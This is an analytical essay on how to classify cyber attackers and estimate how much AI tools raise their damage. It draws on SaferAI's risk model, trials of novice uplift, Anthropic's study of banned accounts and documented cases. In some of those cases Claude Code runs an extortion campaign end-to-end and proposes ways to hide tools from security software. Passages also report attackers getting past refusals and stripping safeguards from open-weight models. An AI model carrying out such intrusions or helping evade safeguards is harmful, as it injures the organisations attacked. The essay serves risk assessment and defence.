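These may just be slips that Zhang could easily correct, but if the person who wrote the definitions can apply them inconsistently, other analysts probably will too. Zhang checked the scheme against thirteen published conditions for a good taxonomy and judged that it met them all, but reports no trial in which several analysts independently classified the same attackers. One condition is that tiers don't overlap, but a group of four fits both C1 and C2, and the size ranges also overlap at 12, 30 and 100. The other part of each definition, such as whether the group has a leader, will often determine which tier applies.

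If two analysts agreed 80% of the time on each of six attributes, and their disagreements were independent, they would produce identical profiles only about 26% of the time.

The closest evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating how severe a software flaw is. A CVSS rater also picks a code for each of eight metrics, and a formula turns the codes into a score. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several metrics inconsistently, even for very common kinds of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating.

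Rating a flaw differs from coding an attacker, but the causes of inconsistency that Wunder and colleagues found are relevant. Problems with the metrics mattered more than the raters' experience, which suggests that Zhang's scheme would benefit more from clearer tiers than from senior analysts. Most of the raters considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

Written instructions somewhat improve agreement between raters. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two security researchers used a rubric to check labels drawn from 25 threat reports. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.62 and 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were judging existing labels, which is probably easier than coding an attacker from scratch.

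Discussion between raters can raise agreement much further. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scoring material about web attacks started with kappas between 0.22 and 0.41 and reached 0.93 to 0.97 after calibration. But according to a note with the results, figures obtained after settling disputed cases show that the raters converged, which isn't the same as independent reliability.

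Testing Zhang's scheme fairly would take little effort. Several analysts could independently code twenty short descriptions of attackers. Zhang would then rewrite the tiers on which they disagreed most, for example by ruling that a rented server counts as I2, and give new descriptions to new analysts. Until someone does this, anyone who publishes a profile should add a sentence of reasoning to each code, so that a reader who would have chosen S2 can at least see why the profile's author chose S3.

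### Irregular's matrix of gains

Irregular's matrix ranks attackers by expertise alone. Its other axis lists three ways AI could make them more dangerous.

| Attacker's expertise | Gains expertise | Gains scale | Uses tools made by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical | Causing harm, given access | Learning that cyberattacks are an option | Access to today's best capabilities |
| Technical, but no expert | Running a whole attack | Learning that cyberattacks are an option | Automated attack tool |
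| Niche expert, such as a cybercrime organisation | Reaching hardened targets | Tailored phishing in bulk | Automated attack tool |
| Cybersecurity expert | Running a long, targeted campaign | Finding and ranking targets | Automated attack tool |
| Nation state | Genuinely new kinds of attack | Massive expansion of such campaigns | Automated attack tool |

A sixth row covers an AI model acting on its own, where the dangers are self-improvement and autonomous replication. Zhang's scheme does not cover this case because it rates people's resources.

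Zhang's profile lists what attackers have before they get the tool. The evaluator has to work out what kind of gain the tool gives them, which determines what to measure. The evaluator would test for a gain in expertise by checking whether the group of five can now complete attacks it previously failed at, and for a gain in scale by counting how many companies it can attack in a week.

The column for tools made by others shows a gap in testing one profile at a time. Suppose an expert at [S4, P4] uses a model to build a simple attack program and sells it to customers at [S1, P1]. A test of the expert alone may show little gain, because experts could already do most of this work. A test of the customers may also show little gain if they get only the raw model, because they can't get past its refusals. Neither test would detect the danger created by the sale. This case is realistic because the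 NCSC expects skilled criminals to sell AI tools to novices.

Criminal groups already divide the work of an attack. Mandiant describes some groups that break into many organisations and pass the access to other groups, which carry out the damaging part of the attack. The median time between the first entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In 30% of ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise. An analyst who gives such an attack a single profile has to merge two groups or ignore one.

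Irregular's matrix is much less precise than Zhang's scheme. It has no definitions or thresholds, so an evaluator can't tell where a "niche expert" stops and a "cybersecurity expert" begins. The two can be used together, with Zhang's codes describing the attacker and Irregular's columns describing the gain to test for. When one group supplies another, each group needs its own profile, and the test should include the product supplied.

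### What a profile adds and what it misses

The best argument for a profile with several attributes is that missing information is hard to overlook. In Zhang's scheme, Magic's talented undergraduate would be T4, C1, and either P2 or P3. But Magic doesn't describe the student's skill with AI, which could completely change a test's result. The student's million-dollar computing budget also falls exactly on the boundary between F3 and F4.

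Zhang compares a profile to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to a method before they see their results. If a developer has to specify the attacker before testing, it can't later choose whichever attacker makes the results look reassuring.

Describing attackers by several attributes produces a very large number of possible attackers. Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four give 12,500 combinations. Many are implausible, such as a penniless attacker with large-scale facilities, but the rest are far too many to test. Earlier authors dealt with this by choosing a few profiles in advance. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) found no recognised standard for the characteristics that best model an attacker. It uses six profiles that Rocchetto had built from 29 properties. Its framework can also assign a probability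 to each profile when the analyst doesn't know who will attack.

*Categorizing Threat*, a report from the US national laboratory Sandia, uses measurable attributes to group attackers into a small number of ranked levels. In Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of slides, the attacker at level 1 has hundreds of technical staff, years or decades to work with, and high ratings for everything else. This grouping keeps the list short, but an attacker with uneven attributes, such as the clerk with access and no skill, is again hard to place.

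Unlike Zhang, Sandia also treats access as a separate attribute. Zhang mentions an "insider position" only as one example of I2, alongside university laboratories and regulated materials. I2 doesn't identify which organisation the insider has access to, or what they can reach there. And if the clerk joins a gang that owns its servers, an analyst who records the gang's highest infrastructure tier will write I3, so the profile won't show that one member can log in to the hospital's records.

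Zhang's scheme also leaves out motive. This was deliberate, since the aim was to classify capacities, but both worked examples depend on motive to make sense. The gang wants money, and the microbiologist is ideologically committed. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a technology does more harm when it appeals to someone who is both very capable and intent on causing a lot of harm. If two groups had identical codes but one wanted a ransom and the other a long power cut, an evaluator would have to test different tasks for each. A number wouldn't capture this difference well, but a line of plain text beside the codes would fix both omissions by stating what the attacker wants and which organisation's systems they can already use.

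Zhang wrote the scheme as a master's capstone at Tsinghua University in June 2026, without the kind of expert consultation behind RAND's ratings. That is a reason to treat its tiers as a draft, but analysts can separate the attributes without using the tiers. They could keep the six headings and write "five people, one week, $50,000" in place of C2, T2 and F3, which most readers would find clearer.

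### When a single scale is enough

A single scale is enough when the decision has only a few levels. For example, a developer choosing how strongly to protect its weights against outsiders mainly needs a cutoff. A scale also works reasonably well for attackers whose strengths rise together, as they mostly do for large intelligence services.

A profile is worth the extra work for someone building a test, who must decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and how much to spend. It also better describes attackers who are strong in one respect and weak in another. AI tools are likely to make such attackers more common, since a tool can help people hack more effectively without giving them money, colleagues or a login.

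Most threat models for an intrusion tool will need both an OC level and a set of attacker profiles. The author can use the OC level to set the limit for outsiders, then write three or four profiles of the attackers within that limit who seem likely to gain most from the tool, and test those. If the tool is an agent that anyone can operate, at least one profile should be at S1 and P1, even if that attacker ranks low on the OC scale.

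## Estimating how much an AI tool adds at each skill level

After choosing which attackers to consider, an analyst has to estimate what the tool would add for each of them. There are four ways it can increase the harm they do. It can let people attack who couldn't before, let each attacker try more often, or make each attempt more likely to succeed. It can also increase the damage from each success, usually by bringing larger or better-defended victims within reach. The expected damage is the product of the four factors:

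*damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success*

Small gains compound under this formula. If a tool raises each factor by 20%, the expected damage roughly doubles.

The factors also need different kinds of evidence. A technical test can show whether a tool makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but not how many people would take up crime if they had the tool.

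### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The most detailed attempt to fill in this formula is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI published in December 2025. The team defined attackers by RAND's OC levels, so an "OC3 actor" is one whose operations reach at most OC3. It combined types of attacker, target and attack into nine scenarios and estimated the economic damage from each, with and without AI.

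| Level | Attack | Estimated damage with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect a company's invoices | Rises, by the most of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rises |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Rises |
| OC3 | Flooding a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises |
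| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large, multi-state utility | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Falls |

The baselines are for attackers who have no AI, or only AI too weak to help them. SaferAI took the baselines from police and government reports, security companies' statistics and past cases, and an outside expert reviewed each baseline.

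To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team asked experts to estimate each factor in the formula, assuming attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. It reported results for two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and 12.5% of BountyBench's. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks the team had selected.

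Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of 50 combinations of factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates.

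For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds. These simulated experts gave one round of estimates, which a human expert checked for implausible values.

The team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picked one expert, drew a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the damage. Many runs gave a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

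Both the simulated and the human experts estimated the small-company scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the study understates the effect of AI in those too.

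### A ransomware gang and a small company

SaferAI documents the small-company scenario most fully. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from its developers. They break in through a flaw in a company's internet-facing software, copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. The victim has 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

**Number of gangs.** The team started from about 700 groups that rent ransomware and assumed that 200 of them had ten members. It estimated that 40% of these attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The team's sources disagreed widely about the share that both steal and encrypt. If it were 80%, the number of gangs and the damage would both double.

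A gang of ten could handle about 150 attempted attacks a year. Working back from the number of victims per criminal gives 350, and assuming that a gang needs one ransom a month to stay together gives 400. The team settled on 200. The estimates of 350 and 400 both assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, which is higher than the team's own estimate.

**Probability of success.** The gang has to get through nine steps: entering the network, running its code, gaining administrator rights, exploring, spreading to other machines, collecting data, staying in contact with its software, sending the data out, and encrypting the victim's files. Multiplying the estimates in that order gives

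0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

Recovering from a successful attack costs the victim about $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 to the average damage per successful attack.

The expected damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000, or about $104 million a year from 128 successful attacks. SaferAI rounds the damage per attack down and gets $102 million.

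The next table repeats this multiplication with the simulated experts' most likely values. The team did not ask for new estimates for steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, so those steps keep their baseline values.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
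| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Damage per year | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

With the AI of late 2025, most of the increase comes from the probability of success, which rises by about 60%, while the number of attempts rises by only 8%. With the stronger AI, the number of gangs also matters.

The bottom row shows how the factors combine, but it is a poor forecast because multiplying best guesses ignores the uncertainty in each of them. SaferAI's simulation for the AI of late 2025 gives a most likely total of $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing the mean of this distribution with the mean of the baseline distribution, and by that measure the damage rises. Comparing the $103 million with the baseline of $102 million doesn't show how much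 AI adds, because the first figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the second is a product of best guesses.

The human experts disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some argued that the biggest barriers to joining the ransomware business are non-technical. For example, LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the gang's name. Others expected newcomers to manage without partnering with a gang by reusing old ransomware code. The experts also doubted that gangs would use all the time they saved to attack more companies, since more attacks attract more police attention.

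They also considered whether AI would mostly help the weaker gangs at this level. It might, but those gangs may carry out few of the attacks. One expert noted that eight sellers account for 80% of the listings of stolen access to company networks, and ransomware may be similarly concentrated. In that case, most of the damage done with an AI tool could come from the strongest gangs, even if the tool helped the weakest gangs most.

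### What the scenarios say about skill

SaferAI found that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the team had selected only scenarios in which it expected AI to help.

The two decreases are also doubtful. In the espionage and large-company scenarios, the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the average, so part of the decrease is an artefact of how the model represented uncertainty.

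Amateur phishing had the largest increase of the nine. Beyond that, SaferAI found no clear relationship between the attackers' level and the increase in damage. It also found that none of the four factors was consistently the most important.

This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to uplift, because the scenarios change the attack and the target along with the attacker. OC1 attackers redirect invoices while OC4 attackers sabotage power grids, so a difference in uplift could come from the attackers' skill or from the kind of attack. To isolate the effect of skill, the team would have had to assign the same attack to attackers at several skill levels.

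Two pairs of scenarios keep the attacker's level fixed and vary the size of the target, to test whether AI lowers the barriers to attacking larger victims. For ransomware, the estimates show little sign of this. AI increases the number of gangs attacking small companies and the number of successful attacks on them, but has much less effect on large companies.

For electricity utilities, the estimated number of groups attacking large utilities grows relative to the number attacking small ones, especially with the stronger AI, but successful attacks grow less against large utilities than against small ones. AI might therefore encourage more groups to try without making them equally successful.

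The method can't account for the most worrying newcomers, those who attack targets that nobody at their skill level attacks today. SaferAI gives the example of amateurs attacking the equipment at a uranium processing plant, which it assumes does not happen now. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so multiplying it still gives zero. The team also left out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because it considered them unrealistic. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will let amateurs attack new kinds of targets.

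An amateur who moves up a level is also easy to miss in the results. If AI lets an amateur join the ransomware business, that person is counted as an additional attacker in an OC3 scenario, and the OC1 scenario shows no gain. Anyone using the formula to compare levels should therefore record where the new attackers come from.

### The claim that novices gain most

Many people expect AI to help the least skilled attackers most, because someone who knows nothing about hacking has the most to learn. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, describes low-skill opportunists as the attackers who "stand to gain the most from AI-assisted coding".

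Early evidence gave this some support. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with the security firm Trail of Bits on some of its first tests of language models. Verdict reported that the institute found the models could help novices with some of the tasks in a cyberattack. But helping with individual tasks is much easier than getting a novice through a whole attack.

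The randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues tested the claim more directly. RAND ran it for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with participants who stood in for lower-skilled attackers. The researchers found little significant uplift, and participants almost never completed the harder challenges, even with AI. When nearly everyone fails a task, a trial can't show whether the tool was useless or brought people closer to success.

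Some of the same researchers reached a very different conclusion a few months later. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on offensive tasks and concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. The comparison mainly shows what the agents can do, but a novice would still have to choose a target and notice when the agent had gone wrong. A trial with novices operating the agents would be better evidence.

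Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing novices using an AI tool. It reports that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. In the researchers' own tests, the instructions were little more than a request to find a vulnerability in a program.

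This result is striking, but it is an anecdote from the company that made the model. The researchers don't report how many engineers tried, how many failed, or what the engineers could have done without the model. The engineers work at an AI company, so they probably know how to write software and direct an AI agent. In Zhang's terms, they have little hacking knowledge but may be very skilled with AI, so they don't represent a teenager with neither skill well.

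Cost may also limit novices, even when a tool removes the need for skill. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a little under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The full search cost about twice RAND's budget for an OC2 operation and twenty times its budget for OC1. An amateur could spend less by searching less thoroughly or choosing easier software.

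Other evidence suggests that skilled people gain more. In March 2026, the training company Hack The Box published results from NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became much more productive, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

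The contest was large, but it was not a randomised trial. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports how many teams registered in each category and does not suggest that the organisers assigned them at random. The teams that entered with AI may therefore have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The analysis also excludes teams that attempted no challenges, which were 28% of the human-only teams and 23% of those with AI.

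Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* suggests why expertise might remain valuable even with a very capable model. Models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers, and are likely to do worse on industrial control systems and the software inside medical devices. An attacker who understands one of these systems could guide the model, while a novice would have to rely on it where it is weakest. Uplift measured on web browsers may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model would help a novice attack a hospital's infusion pumps.

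*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice, who kept logs and field notes, for almost a year as they learned to use an AI security agent and attempted contest challenges. A study like this can identify where a beginner gets stuck, which helps in designing a trial, but one person's experience isn't enough to estimate uplift.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. An AI that needs frequent direction is most useful to people who can recognise a bad suggestion, which would explain why the novices in RAND's trial struggled and experienced contest teams did well. People who couldn't have done the work themselves benefit most from an agent that completes it alone. If this explanation is right, novices will gain little until agents become reliable, and then gain a lot suddenly. The evidence is consistent with this, but no single trial has tested both kinds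 of tool on people at several skill levels.

### Two ways to measure a gain

Part of the dispute is about whether "most" refers to the relative or the absolute increase in success. Suppose an agent raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 2%, and a professional gang's from 10% to 20%. The novice's chance becomes 20 times as high, while the gang's doubles. But if each makes 100 attempts, the agent adds about two successes for the novice and ten for the gang. If all attackers tried equally often, the agent would add more successful attacks by novices than by gangs only if novices outnumbered gangs by more than about five to one.

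Anyone who writes that novices gain most should therefore say whether they mean relative gain or added harm. Novices plausibly get the largest relative gain from the agents of 2026, at least on technical tasks that the agent can complete alone. The added harm depends on how many novices would attack and what damage they would do, and the tests have measured neither.

Grading tasks by difficulty addresses a different question. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests since November 2023 and describes AI systems quickly overtaking expert baselines. The institute measures the difficulty of cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its previous estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber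 capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new projection.

These results show what the tool can do alone, but the uplift depends on the attacker. If an agent reliably completes a task that takes an expert eight hours, it saves the expert up to a day's work, which leaves time for more attempts. A novice gains an ability they didn't have, so their probability of success rises.

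### Assumptions behind the estimates

SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, citing the many reports of people getting around safeguards. It suggests that later versions could multiply the damage by the probability that an attacker gets access. That probability is unlikely to be the same at every skill level, since skilled attackers are probably better at getting past refusals like those in RAND's trial. So as long as developers restrict the best models, assuming full access probably exaggerates novices' gains the most.

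Models with published weights weaken this protection because, as Golden Gate Institute points out, users can easily remove their filters. Blake Crosley's *Project Glasswing* cites a September 2026 Anthropic report that one such model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of known flaws, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. This is a second-hand account of a single benchmark. But if the result is representative, novices could get roughly the same capability as Mythos Preview without a developer's permission about five months after Anthropic announced that restricted model.

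The estimates also age quickly. If the doubling time of 4.7 months held for a year, the tasks that AI can complete would become about six times as long. A single new model can bring an even larger change. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. SaferAI's figures for the AI of late 2025 therefore describe tools that attackers can now replace with much better ones. Its figures for the stronger AI are probably a closer guide to the tools of late 2026, but they aren't an upper limit.

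Even for 2025, the estimates were only loosely linked to the benchmarks. The best model on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To get a single level of ability, the team added these ranks and treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones, so the experts were estimating the effect of an AI with considerably different abilities from the real model's.

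Benchmarks and contests also lack many of the difficulties of a real attack. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for negotiating a ransom, so it used Cybench, partly because some Cybench tasks involve cryptography. Several of the human experts doubted that an AI's coding skill was strong evidence of its ability to negotiate. Carlini and colleagues gave the model the source code of each program in an isolated environment, where no security team was watching for an intruder. An attacker on a hospital network may have to work without the source code while avoiding detection.

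SaferAI's estimates also assume that defences stay the same. If companies use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems, attackers' chances of success could rise by less than estimated, or fall. SaferAI left out defenders' use of AI because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster, which is reasonable in the short term but less so over several years.

Finally, the ransomware gang starts with no access to its victim, so the figures don't apply to an employee who already has a login.

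## Checking the classes against recorded attackers

Trials, contests and expert estimates all use substitutes for real attackers. Records of actual attacks show what people at each skill level did with AI, but not what they would have done without it. An analyst who checks a classification against these records therefore still has to estimate each attacker's original ability from clues.

### 832 banned accounts

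When Anthropic detects attackers using its models, it can see what they asked the models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched the summary against ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

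The team chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because the evidence was detailed enough to match to the catalogue. That probably favours people who used Claude heavily. The sample omits attackers who escaped detection and those who used only other companies' models or open models they ran themselves. The study also treats each account as one actor, so a gang with five accounts could count five times.

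Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks. They used it to write malware in 560 accounts (67.3%), and to move laterally through a network they had already entered in only 54 (6.5%). Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to find user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts are modest, but we would expect them if attackers were starting to trust AI with the later stages of an intrusion.

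### How the study scores risk

Each account receives a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | A model able to enable the harm requested; access through a programming interface or a coding agent |
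| Impact | 0 to 30 | High scores from safety classifiers; serious actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators |

"Vulnerability" here concerns the AI model and how people access it, whereas in security the word usually means a flaw in the victim's systems.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice someone who has built working malware but hasn't yet used it on anyone. If this person gets 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, adding gives 55, while multiplying gives 0. They also want to notice an inexperienced user who has no malicious intent but produces a dangerous exploit by accident.

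Unlike SaferAI's formula, the score in Anthropic's study doesn't estimate harm. A high score means that defenders should look at the account first, but a planner can't assume that an attacker who scores 80 will do twice as much damage as one who scores 40.

Claude itself grades technical sophistication, one component of the threat part, from each account's prompts and tool use. It considers the expertise required, the operator's skill, whether the tools are custom-made and how deep the capability goes. This makes it hard to separate the person's skill from the AI's, since an amateur who tells an agent to build a custom tool may leave a record that looks like an expert's. Guru and colleagues do not report any comparison of Claude's grades with those of human graders.

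### Skill, technique counts and danger

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most accounts were low risk in the first period, and most were medium risk in the second. The team acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Skill explained little of the difference in risk between accounts. When the team took sophistication out of the risk score and compared it with the rest of the score, the correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques an account used was similar, at 0.27. But errors in grading tend to weaken a correlation, so the real link between skill and risk could be stronger than the study suggests.

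Guru and colleagues also point out that removing sophistication leaves the ranking of the 832 accounts almost unchanged. This is less informative than it sounds, because both rankings are based on mostly the same points.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary accompanying the study, reports that the least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. According to Guru and colleagues, 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced and mature operation five years ago. But the count covers only what people used Claude for, so an expert who did most of an intrusion by hand and asked Claude to fix one script would be counted as using very few techniques.

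The kind of work people gave the AI was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted the score nearly as well. Part of this gap may come from the scoring itself, because investigators gave points for likely consequences, and these are usually worse when an attacker is moving through a live network than when one is drafting code.

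The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues' main conclusion is that the difference came from scaffolding, the code and tools that an attacker builds around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another. The campaign's scaffolding let the AI run commands and decide what to try next without waiting for an operator.

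This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from that one campaign. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI orchestrating an attack, so the technique counts can't show how common such scaffolding was among the other accounts. A better test would be to code all 832 accounts for scaffolding and check whether it predicts harm better than skill does.

If the conclusion holds, it supports Zhang's decision to record skill with AI separately from skill at hacking. But scaffolding may not distinguish attackers for long. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, free public frameworks now reproduce much of what the espionage group built. An attacker can download one instead of learning to build it.

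### Four attackers with and without AI

Investigators have described some attackers in enough detail to classify them individually. The next table places four on RAND's scale. The levels are estimates, because none of the investigators used the scale and none saw the attacker work without AI.

| Attacker | Likely limit without AI | With AI | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | OC1 | No recorded intrusion; a product that others could use at OC2 | Expertise |
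| Lone extortionist, 2025 | OC2 | OC2 against many victims, possibly OC3 against one | Labour |
| State-sponsored group, 2025 | OC4 | OC4, with less work by people | Labour |
| Firewall intruder, 2026 | OC1 or low OC2 | OC2 against many victims | Scale, and some expertise |

The ransomware seller had the least skill of the four. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a UK-based seller who had been active on criminal forums since at least January of that year and charged $400 to $1,200 per package. The seller apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix faults in the program without Claude. The report mentions no victims, so there is no intrusion to rate. The danger comes from what the customers might do, as in the earlier example of an expert who sells an attack program to novices, though this seller was close to being a novice too.

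The same report covers a lone extortionist who may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The extortionist stole data and threatened to publish it, demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in most cases. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into them, sorted the stolen files and used the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. When a first attempt to hide the attack tools from security software failed, it proposed others. The report doesn't say whether anyone paid.

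OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". The extortionist put in few hours, but their contribution was probably important. They had given Claude a file with preferred methods and rules for prioritising targets, which suggests they already knew how this kind of crime works.

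RAND rates single operations, so the extortionist's total of 17 victims in a month isn't a reason to move them up to OC3. If one capable professional could have broken into each victim within several weeks, these were 17 OC2 operations, even though a person without AI would have needed far longer to complete them all. OC3 would be right only if at least one victim was beyond what such a professional could manage. One victim, a defence contractor, might qualify, but the report doesn't show how well defended it was.

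The state-sponsored group behind the campaign reported in November 2025 already had access to skilled people. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to China. *GTG-1002*, a web summary named after Anthropic's label for the group, puts the number of targeted organisations at about 30 and quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI executed 80–90% of tactical operations. Guru and colleagues confirm that the group got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. People set the strategy and directed the final download of the stolen data.

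AI didn't obviously raise this group's skill level. The group connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools, which a much less capable attacker could also obtain. AI did save the group labour. If the people really had only 10–20% of the work left to do, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The increase would be smaller if the remaining work, such as choosing targets and reviewing stolen material, took longer per task than the work they gave to AI.

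### The firewall intruder

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the fourth attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Some organisations owned several, so there were fewer victims than firewalls. The attacker used passwords stored on the firewalls to enter the networks behind them, and in several organisations stole the complete database of user credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which often precedes ransomware, but AWS doesn't report that any followed.

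Amazon also develops AI models and sells access to them, so it isn't a neutral observer. But it found the campaign in a different way from Anthropic. The intruder had left attack plans, source code and victims' data unprotected on a public server. Investigators could therefore see that the intruder had used at least two commercial AI services, whereas a single developer would normally see only the use of its own. They could also read the intruder's notes on what went wrong.

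The intruder got in where organisations had exposed a firewall's management page to the internet and protected it with a weak password and no second login step. AWS did not see the intruder exploit flaws in the firewalls themselves. Anything beyond the simplest automated attacks mostly failed because the victim had repaired the flaw, closed the connection or used a version that the attack didn't work on. The AI produced technically accurate commands, but the intruder couldn't adapt them when conditions differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

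AWS rates the intruder's own ability as low to medium and judges that the campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. Both judgements fit the evidence if we distinguish the breadth of an attack from its depth. AI let one weak attacker reach hundreds of systems, but it didn't let that attacker get past competent defences. A test that gave the same person one well-maintained network would have found little uplift and no sign that they could run such a broad campaign.

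### Sophistication as a clue after an attack

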